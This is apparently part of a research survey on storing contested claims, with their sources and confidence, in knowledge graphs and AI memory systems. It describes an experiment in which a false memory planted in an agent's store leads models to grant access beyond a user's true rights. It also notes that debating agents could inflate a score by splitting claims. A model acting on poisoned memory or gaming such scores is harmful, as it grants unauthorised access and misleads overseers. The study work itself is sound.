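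Vitali and Pasqual (2026), in *Provenance-Enhanced Statements in Knowledge Graphs*, point out that an attribution and the claim it contains can be true or false independently. Archbishop Ussher dated the creation of the Earth to 4004 BC, so attributing that date to him is correct even though the date is wrong. "According to Giorgio Vasari, Picasso painted *Guernica*" contains a true claim but a false attribution, since Vasari died three centuries before Picasso was born. Software that checks whether a source contains a claim therefore checks only the attribution.

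They also argue that giving a source for a statement often signals doubt, because people don't attribute facts that seem obvious. This is true of ordinary speech, but a program can't treat a source as a sign of doubt if the database attaches one to every statement.

### Nanopublications

A nanopublication packages one scientific claim so that other researchers can cite it. It has one named graph for the claim, one for its provenance and one for publication details, plus a short header that links them. *Provenance-Driven Nanopublications*, by Menotti, Marchesin and colleagues, gives the example of a claim that the gene ANP32A suppresses pancreatic tumours. The provenance graph records that software derived the claim from the scientific literature, and the publication details include the nanopublication's creator and a date in November 2023. More than ten million nanopublications are publicly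 available.

A standard nanopublication allows only one source per claim, so it can't show that ten papers support a link between a gene and a cancer and two refute it. Menotti and colleagues add a graph that lists the supporting and conflicting evidence and can record how reliable each piece is. They published 197,511 claims about genes and cancer in this form. The graph is optional, so existing software still works, but software that ignores it will read only the conclusion and miss the conflicting evidence.

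### Wikidata and semantic units

Wikidata, the open database that volunteers maintain alongside Wikipedia, stores every claim as a reified statement with room for sources. Qualifiers add details, such as the year a population figure was correct. Each statement also has a rank of preferred, normal or deprecated. According to Vitali and Pasqual, adding a statement again as a plain triple promotes it to a fact. A painting can therefore have several recorded attributions, with only one asserted as fact.

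Vitali and Pasqual consider the ranks coarse and informal. Two statements with normal rank might be rival attributions, or they might both be true, like the names of someone's two children. An editor can add a qualifier naming someone who disputes a statement, but a program will detect the dispute only if it is written to check for that qualifier.

Vogt proposes splitting a database into "semantic units", each with its own graph and permanent identifier. The statement that a certain apple weighs 204.56 grams would be one unit, and a separate layer would record who asserted it and when. Units can refer to other units, so one could contain the claim that minimum-wage rises reduce employment, a second could record that a particular economist believes the first, and a third could hold an objection to it. Each unit also specifies which system of logic it follows, if any, so that a reasoning program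 can select the ones it can process. Vogt accepts that programs won't be able to reason about the rest, but thinks recording their content matters more.

### Separate worlds for rival theories

Experts usually disagree about whole theories, which can share individual claims. Vitali and Pasqual count at least six theories of who painted the *Salvator Mundi* besides the well-known attribution to Leonardo. Leonardo appears in at least three theories, either alone or with other painters of his school. A program that pooled every statement naming Leonardo as a painter of the work would mix theories that can't all be right.

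The DEC framework puts statements with the same provenance into a "cognitive world", separate from a core of accepted facts called "reality". If one source attributes a work to Leonardo and another attributes it to Boltraffio, each attribution goes in its own world, and a reasoning program can draw conclusions within each. The dataset can contain both attributions without contradiction because neither is in the core.

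DEC stands for doxastic, epistemic and conjectural, the logics of belief, knowledge and conjecture. If □ᵢφ means that claim φ holds in the world of person i, the logic of knowledge includes the rule

□ᵢφ → φ

because nobody can know something false. A claim in a world of knowledge can therefore pass into the core. The logic of belief has no such rule, so a believed claim stays where it is. This means that the verb in the source matters. "Kemp discovered that Leonardo painted it" implies that Leonardo did, whereas "Kemp supposed" doesn't. Someone still has to choose the verb, and to call a disputed attribution a discovery is to take a side.

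Passing facts from the core into a person's world is risky too. Lois Lane believes that Superman can fly, but she doesn't know that he is Clark Kent, so she doesn't believe that Clark Kent can fly. A program that freely applied core facts inside her world would wrongly conclude that she does.

Claims can also gain or lose acceptance. For much of the twentieth century, doctors blamed stomach ulcers mainly on stress, lifestyle and excess acid. A rival theory from the early 1980s was that a bacterium, *Helicobacter pylori*, caused them, and clinical evidence later settled the matter in its favour. Vitali and Pasqual call such a change a "settlement", and want databases to record that a theory's status has changed instead of overwriting the old theory. Their prototype reasoning program moves claims into the core under set conditions and detects disagreements between worlds.

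### Knowledge Pack 1

Kompanchenko designed Knowledge Pack 1 for language models to read directly. A pack is a folder of plain text files. The main file starts with a short legend that explains the notation, then lists current claims. Other files can hold the sources and claims that newer ones have replaced. Each claim has a confidence from 0 to 1, references to its evidence, a date, and a code for whether the author observed, computed or inferred it, or took it from someone else's report.

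An optional field records how thoroughly the author has looked into the claim: "assumed", "investigated" or "exhaustive". This would distinguish two claims from the start of this report that are both at 50%. The claim about the village council vote would be marked "assumed" because nobody has looked it up, and the claim about the plant extract would be marked "exhaustive" because it followed a full search, which found one small trial.

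Links between claims show whether one supports, requires, refines, replaces or contradicts another. The author can leave a contradiction unclassified, mark it as an error in one of the claims, or mark it as a tension in which both claims are informative, perhaps because they rest on different methods. Kompanchenko recommends flagging unclassified contradictions and errors, but not tensions, for review after 90 days without new evidence.

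A dispute can still easily get lost, as the specification's own example shows. The pack on solar power contains a minority claim that costs are approaching a floor, marked as a tension worth preserving. The pack also includes questions to test whether a model has understood it. For the question of whether the fall in costs is slowing down, the pack lists "approaching floor" among the phrases the answer should not contain, so a model that fairly reported the minority view could fail.

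The format also has no field for who holds a claim, so an author has to name the holder in the text or in the entry for the source. MPAI, a standards body, has a record format that includes who holds a belief and who attributes it to them. Its possible states are "known", "believed", "false-belief", "uncertain" and "unknown", none of which obviously fits a claim on which experts are split.

### The Epistemic Audit Graph

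The *Epistemic Audit Graph* keeps a source's exact wording separate from what an editor inferred from it. A claim can be proposed, contested, weakened, parked or reopened. Weakened and parked claims stay in the record, along with the reason for the downgrade and the conditions under which editors should reopen them. Software can check whether the required evidence has been entered, but people decide whether it is good enough.

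Doubts about evidence also carry over to the conclusions drawn from it. In a demonstration called *Uncertainty Travels Through Inference*, a piece of evidence depends on one condition, and the inference from it adds a second. The resulting claim is set aside with both conditions attached. For the plant extract, the first condition might be that patients didn't know which treatment they were getting, and the second that results from forty patients at one clinic apply to patients elsewhere. An ordinary citation of the trial would not include either condition.

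### The CHAL Belief Schema

In *Multi-Agent Debate for Belief Optimization in Defeasible Domains*, Giovannelli and Kent (2026) designed a record for AI agents that debate questions where a better argument could defeat any position. Each agent's record contains a thesis, definitions, assumptions, evidence, claims, counterpositions and uncertainties. In a debate about the minimum wage, the definitions would specify what counts as a moderate rise, and one assumption might be that neighbouring counties are comparable.

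Definitions, assumptions, evidence and claims each have a strength from 0 to 1, and none can be stronger than the weakest element it depends on. If an opponent gets the assumption about counties reduced to 0.3, the software caps every claim that relies on it at 0.3. Agents revise their records through small, separate edits, so a reader can see what changed after each exchange.

The strength of the thesis is less informative because it depends on both the average strength of the claims and how many there are. One claim of strength 0.8 gives a thesis strength of 0.40, and four such claims give 0.64, so an agent trying to maximize this number could split one claim into four. The counterpositions also don't automatically lower any strength. Giovannelli and Kent expect cross-examination to expose inflated numbers, but that may be optimistic, since they also cite research in which models became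 more confident over successive rounds of debate.

### An illustrative record

In the example record below, the province of Westmark, the two groups of researchers and their findings are invented. Most of the fields come from Knowledge Pack 1. The last three rows follow the *Epistemic Audit Graph*, and the "held by" row adds the holder, which Knowledge Pack 1 leaves out.

| Field | Claim 1 | Claim 2 |
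|---|---|---|
| Statement | Westmark's 2019 minimum-wage rise reduced teenage employment | Westmark's 2019 minimum-wage rise did not reduce teenage employment |
| Held by | Harbour Institute | Economists at Westmark University |
| Confidence | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| Type | Reported | Reported |
| Evidence | Comparison with provinces that have similar industries: 3% fewer teenage jobs | Comparison with counties just across the border: no clear change |
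| Date | 2 November 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
| Depth | Investigated | Investigated |
| Relation | Contradicts claim 2 | Contradicts claim 1 |
| State | Contested | Contested |
| Reason | Researchers disagree about which places make a fair comparison | Same |
| Review if | The province releases its payroll records for 2018 to 2020 | Same |

The statement names one place and one year so that evidence could in principle settle it. "Held by" means that the claim is recorded without being endorsed. The confidence is the record-keeper's own, and the Harbour Institute may well be 90% sure of claim 1. Neither number is the share of economists who agree with the claim. The two numbers add up to 1 because the claims are exact opposites.

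"Reported" means the record-keeper took the finding from the researchers without checking their calculations. The evidence field gives the method as well as the result because the researchers disagree about the method. A real record would also link to the studies. The date is when the record-keeper entered the claim. "Investigated" means the record-keeper compared several sources but could have searched further.

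The relation is a plain contradiction. Calling it a tension would also be defensible, because each study is informative, but that label would exempt the pair from the 90-day review, and payroll records might show which claim is wrong. The state and the reason show a model that the claim is disputed and what the dispute is about, and the last field shows an editor what to look out for.

### How the proposals compare

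| | What it records | How conflict appears | Who maintains it | Testing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nanopublications, as extended by Menotti and colleagues | One claim, its provenance and the evidence for and against | List of conflicting evidence | Publishers, often using extraction software | 197,511 published; three language models judged the truth of 45,649 |
| Wikidata | Claims with sources, qualifiers and ranks | Several statements side by side | Volunteers | In large-scale public use |
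| Semantic units | Statements, and statements about them | One unit refers to another | Subject experts and ontology engineers | Templates and worked examples |
| Cognitive worlds | Theories grouped by provenance | Separate worlds | Whoever builds the dataset | Prototype reasoning program |
| Knowledge Pack 1 | Claims with confidence, evidence, depth and links | Three kinds of contradiction | Each pack's author | Checks of file format; no reported comparison with prose |
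| *Epistemic Audit Graph* | Claim states, reasons and reopening conditions | "Contested" state | Human editors, with AI drafts allowed | Example cases in six subjects; none with language models as users |
| CHAL Belief Schema | An agent's thesis and everything it rests on | Counterpositions, and differences between agents | The debating models | Experiments that vary the debate's settings |

The formats meant for language models have the least evidence behind them. Kompanchenko published twelve checks with version 0.7 of Knowledge Pack 1, and a May 2026 revision increased the number to nineteen. They test whether software accepts well-formed packs and rejects faulty ones. There is a design for a benchmark but no reported result from it. The nearest thing to a result is an anecdote in which an AI model, given a pack on a company's fundraising, detected that the stated time until the money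 ran out didn't match the sum raised and the rate of spending, but it might have detected the same error in an ordinary memo.

The *Epistemic Audit Graph* project describes its use in language models' memory as "a future hypothesis". But Giovannelli and Kent ran experiments with models and found that the values assigned to the model judging the arguments determined the overall direction of the debate. An agent's final record may therefore reflect the choice of judge as much as the evidence.

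## Connecting a language model to a belief store

A belief store is a database outside the model that holds claims with their confidence, sources and conflicts. Software has to write claims into it, update them, resolve conflicts between them and turn them back into sentences for a user. Most tests of these steps use assistants' memory systems, which save facts between conversations. Those facts mostly concern people and projects, so they are simpler than contested claims about the minimum wage. Even so, *HaluMem* (2025), a benchmark that tests extraction, updating and question answering separately, found persistent weaknesses at every stage.

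### Writing a claim down

Memory products such as mem0 and LangMem use a language model to extract short, standalone facts from each conversation. *Manufactured Confidence* (Kwon, 2026) tested how this extraction affects a claim's apparent certainty. The test used five remarks, some casual and some formal, which mentioned that someone called Alice had become an administrator. One was an aside in a complaint about a broken coffee machine, and mem0 stored it as "Alice was promoted to admin around June 19, 2026." With each of four extraction models, mem0 stored the claim without any sign of doubt in at least four of the five cases.

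Kwon counts this as removing a hedge, but none of the five remarks contained a word like "probably". The record mainly omitted that somebody had mentioned it in passing. A smaller test of Zep, which stores memories as a graph, used explicit hedges about twelve people. Zep never turned "probably an admin" into a flat fact, but it did so with "rumor has it" in 11 of 12 cases and dropped the attribution from claims attributed to a user in all 12, though it also kept the original message.

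These losses matter because models act on the wording they retrieve. Kwon put a false claim about Alice's access rights into the memory of five models that decided on access requests. When the memory said "Alice's clearance is admin", all five wrongly granted 81% of requests, which were all the requests that exceeded Alice's true level but were open to an administrator. With "probably" added, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Haiku 4.5 wrongly granted none, and the other three granted 24% to 40%. Adding "a user states" clearly helped only Haiku, and four of the five models treated "reportedly" exactly like a flat statement. GPT-5.4, tested separately, wrongly granted only 5% of requests when the claim was worded as hearsay.

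Where the doubt was recorded also mattered. When the memory itself described the claim as recorded but never verified, wrong grants fell to almost zero in all five models. A separate note beside an unqualified claim made no difference to GPT-4o mini or Qwen 2.5 72B. Belief stores may have the same problem, since many record formats keep confidence in a separate field.

Part of the problem is easy to fix. When Kwon told the extraction model to preserve hedges and attributions, wrong grants based on hearsay fell from 45% to 10%, and the models still acted on confident statements. Outdated facts are harder to handle because no extraction method can record a change that nobody mentions. When a conversation never mentioned that Alice's rights had lapsed, both mem0 and LangMem kept the old claim, and Sonnet granted about 70% of the requests. Wrong grants fell to zero when the models could check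 a staff directory, though Kwon had ensured the directory was correct.

### Updating it

When a second report about something arrives, a store can simply keep the latest one. Singh (2026), in *When Does Belief-Based Agent Memory Help?*, built a system that instead keeps a probability for each possible value, such as each place a person might work. If a report names value x and has reliability r, Bayes' rule gives

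new P(x) = r P(x) / [r P(x) + (1 − r)(1 − P(x))/(n − 1)]

where n is the number of possible values. Suppose the store gives 80% to a meeting being on Tuesday and 20% to Thursday, and someone says it's on Thursday. If the report has a reliability of 0.6, the probability of Thursday rises to 27%. At 0.95 it rises to 83%.

An ordinary extraction step doesn't estimate how reliable each report is, so every report gets the same reliability. If that value is 0.99, one report raises the probability of Thursday from 20% to 96%, which is nearly the same as keeping the latest entry. The Bayesian update therefore had no clear advantage on 385 questions from LoCoMo, a standard benchmark about long conversations. An AI judge gave it 69.6 out of 100, compared with 72.5 for keeping the latest entry. On a stricter measure of word overlap, the scores were 36.8 and 36.3. Keeping a list of every value the system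 had seen was more useful. Without that list, the judge's score fell to 66.6.

Singh then had the extraction model estimate reliability from wording. It gave confident statements 0.95 on average and hedged ones 0.23. The test used 60 invented scenarios in which statements about something conflicted or went out of date. In the 48 scenarios where confident statements were usually true, the Bayesian system always identified the current value. Always keeping the latest entry scored 67%, and a language model that read all the original statements scored 90%, which is five fewer scenarios than the Bayesian system. In the other 12, the true statement was hedged and a false one was confident, and the Bayesian system got all of them wrong.

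The formula also gives odd results for hedged reports. A report raises the probability of the value it states only if r is greater than 1/n. With two possible days and a reliability of 0.23, "I think it's Thursday" would lower the probability of Thursday from 20% to 7%. A hedged report should usually be weak support for what it says, so the reliability scale needs a floor at 1/n.

Like subjective logic's rule for combining sources, the formula also counts every article about the same study as separate evidence.

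### Resolving conflicts

The simplest way to handle a contradiction is to overwrite the old claim. *Agent Zero Memory* (Zhu and Wu, 2026) reports that mem0 does this, whereas Zep keeps the old claim but marks it as invalid. (Zhu and Wu's company makes a competing system.) If a team moves a launch from March to May, a store that overwrites can return the new date but not when the team changed it.

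Overwriting makes even less sense for a scientific dispute, because a new paper that disagrees with an old one doesn't cancel it. *Stored Is Not Supported* (He and Yu, 2026) describes a design that keeps both. If two current claims contradict each other and each has enough support, the software returns both with a "conflicted" flag, and the assistant must either report the disagreement or give no answer.

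Corrections from users need another rule, because a store that accepts all of them will contain whatever the last user said. The system in *Truth for Believable AI* (Cochinescu, 2026) accepts a correction to a stored claim only if the stored confidence is below 0.75 or a separate collection of documents supports the correction. The test used Qwen2.5-0.5B, a very small model, and simulated conversations about the capitals of 60 countries. The system accepted 12 of 27 true corrections to stored claims (44%) and 19 of 131 false ones (15%).

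The rule therefore rejected most false corrections, but it also rejected more than half of the true ones. Its success depended largely on the documents, which covered 34 of the countries and were almost all up to date. The rule also accepts any correction to a claim that isn't in the store yet, so it accepted 62 false ones. For a contested claim, the store should record both positions instead of accepting or rejecting a correction.

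Two earlier systems tried to remove contradictions altogether. *BeliefBank* (Kassner, Tafjord and colleagues, 2021) started with a question-answering model that would agree both that a pine is a plant and that it is a vertebrate. The system stored the model's yes-or-no answers, weighted by confidence, along with hand-checked rules such as "if X is a dog, X has a tail". A MaxSAT solver then looked for the true and false labels that minimized the total weight of broken rules and overturned answers. It rejected "a pine is a vertebrate" because rejecting "a pine is a plant" would have broken more rules, including one about trees.

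The solver raised the F1 score for identifying true statements from 69 to 86, and the share of applicable rules that the answers satisfied from 73% to 96%. But it also changed a correct answer and concluded that a rat is a cat, because rats have tails and catch mice.

BeliefBank's successor, REFLEX, had the model generate its own supporting statements and rules. *Language Models with Rationality* (Kassner, Tafjord and colleagues, 2023) reports that consistency on one set of science questions rose from 87% to 96%, but accuracy rose only from 79.4% to 79.9%. In a sample of 50 wrong answers, about 30% involved false beliefs that the solver had failed to correct, because the model was either very confident in them or had little evidence against them.

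BeliefBank probably gained more accuracy because its rules contained knowledge from outside the model. But the two studies used different models and questions, so they don't test this directly. Neither system suits contested claims, because the solver has to label every statement true or false. If the store held conflicting claims about the minimum wage, the solver would make it consistent by labeling one side's claims false.

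### Turning a stored claim into a sentence

Once the store has a claim, the assistant needs a rule for how firmly to state it. Cochinescu uses a fixed table based on the claim's source and confidence. The confidence is the lower of the answer's average token probability and its agreement with eight repeat answers.

| Source of the claim | Confidence below 0.40 | 0.40 to 0.75 | 0.75 or more |
|---|---|---|---|
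| The model's training | Decline | Strong hedge | Assert |
| A retrieved document | Strong hedge | Light hedge | Assert |
| An inference from other claims | Decline | Strong hedge | Light hedge |
| The user, in this session | Strong hedge | Light hedge | Light hedge |
| Any source (comparison version) | Strong hedge | Light hedge | Assert |

Suppose the system has 0.8 confidence that a city is in Africa. If it retrieved this from a document, it states this without a hedge. If it inferred the continent from the name of the country, it uses a light hedge, such as "I believe". At 0.3 confidence, it hedges strongly if the claim came from a document and declines to answer if the claim came from training.

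The table follows three design rules. The assistant never plainly asserts something it inferred, never presents what a user has just told it as its own knowledge, and declines instead of hedging when a claim comes from training and confidence is low. The first two rules are sensible, but a hedge is a poor way to carry them out. If a user has just told the assistant the date of their flight, the reply "I believe it's on 3 May" suggests needless doubt. "You told me it's on 3 May" would give the source instead, but the system has no such wording.

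The results show a problem with using expressions of doubt to signal an answer's source. All of the lightly hedged answers were inferences or things a user had said, and 97% were right. When answer agreement was the only measure of confidence, they were right slightly more often than the plain assertions (97% versus 95%), so a listener who took "I believe" as a sign of doubt would have trusted the less accurate group more.

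The table reduced confident errors. A version that always asserted its answer gave a confident false answer 8.7% of the time, compared with 1.8% for the full system, though the full system also answered fewer questions (83% versus 93%). The comparison version, which ignored sources, had a confident error rate of 3.1%. The further reduction of 1.2 points fell short of the two-point difference that Cochinescu had set in advance as meaningful. Most of the benefit therefore came from taking confidence into account.

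The choice of confidence measure mattered more. If we treat the four levels of wording as a confidence scale and leave out the declined questions, the AUROC is 0.41 with token probability and 0.66 with answer agreement. With token probability, wrong answers tended to get firmer wording than right ones. The model gave one out-of-date capital an average token probability of 0.94. But 60 facts are too few to be sure of either AUROC, and Cochinescu put the plausible range for answer agreement at 0.45 to 0.89. Larger models might also behave differently.

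The system can also admit mistakes, in the form "I was wrong about X". All 42 revisions it marked as acknowledged matched an accepted change in its log, as the software guarantees. But in 10 of the 31 admissions it wrote out, it took back something it had stored but never said in that conversation.

### Holding a claim and being entitled to assert it

Cochinescu's table relies on the source and confidence in the record being right. He and Yu add a check before the assistant speaks. They point out that a stored claim can lack adequate support and that a verified sender can still be mistaken. If an assistant guesses from a few recipes that a user is vegetarian, and a later summary saves the guess as a fact, the assistant still isn't entitled to say "you told me you're vegetarian".

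Their design traces each claim back to its original sources, and two claims count as independent support only if they share no original source. Ten articles about one minimum-wage study would then count once, which would fix the repeated counting in Singh's formula. This works only if the records are complete. If two papers used the same survey data but the store doesn't record that, they will look independent. The check also covers whether a claim is still current and whether the assistant may disclose it to this user. If the store contains no support for a claim, the assistant may say that it has no record of it, but not that the claim is false.

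He and Yu tested the rules on 24 handwritten cases. In 19, the assistant was supposed to withhold or qualify the claim. The full check let none of these claims through unqualified and allowed the other five, which were well supported. A simpler rule based on source labels let through 18 of the 19, and one that treated everything in memory as fact let through all 19. But He and Yu wrote both the rules and the cases, and the claims were already in structured form. No language model was involved, so the test shows that the software follows its rules, but not that a model can correctly extract claims from ordinary conversation.

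### Does a store solve the problem?

An article might say that a plant extract "may" shorten migraines, and the extraction model might save this as "The extract shortens migraines". A second model then scores the claim 0.95 based on this confident wording. Cochinescu's table allows a plain assertion because the source is a retrieved document. The user gets a stronger claim than the article made, even though the update formula and the wording table both worked as designed.

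A belief store leaves much of the original problem unsolved, because a model still has to decide what a source claims, how reliable it is and how to phrase the answer. A mistake in one of these steps can carry through all the later ones. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Agent Traces to Trust*, found no benchmark in their catalogue that tests the complete chain from source to answer. They also warn that a record of what influenced an answer differs from a record of what supports it, since a false memory can cause a model's action without justifying it.

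But such mistakes are easier to find in a belief store. If the record links to the article, a reader or another program can compare the two sentences, detect that "may" is missing and correct the entry.

The test results favour simple stores that keep each claim's original wording, date and speaker, and never delete a claim when a new one contradicts it. They give less reason to add elaborate scoring, because in Singh's scenarios a model that read all the original statements did almost as well as the Bayesian system. The tests used Gemini 2.5 Flash, a model from 2025, and a current model might close the gap. Rereading every statement takes more computation as the history grows, so a large store would still need a way to select which statements the model reads.
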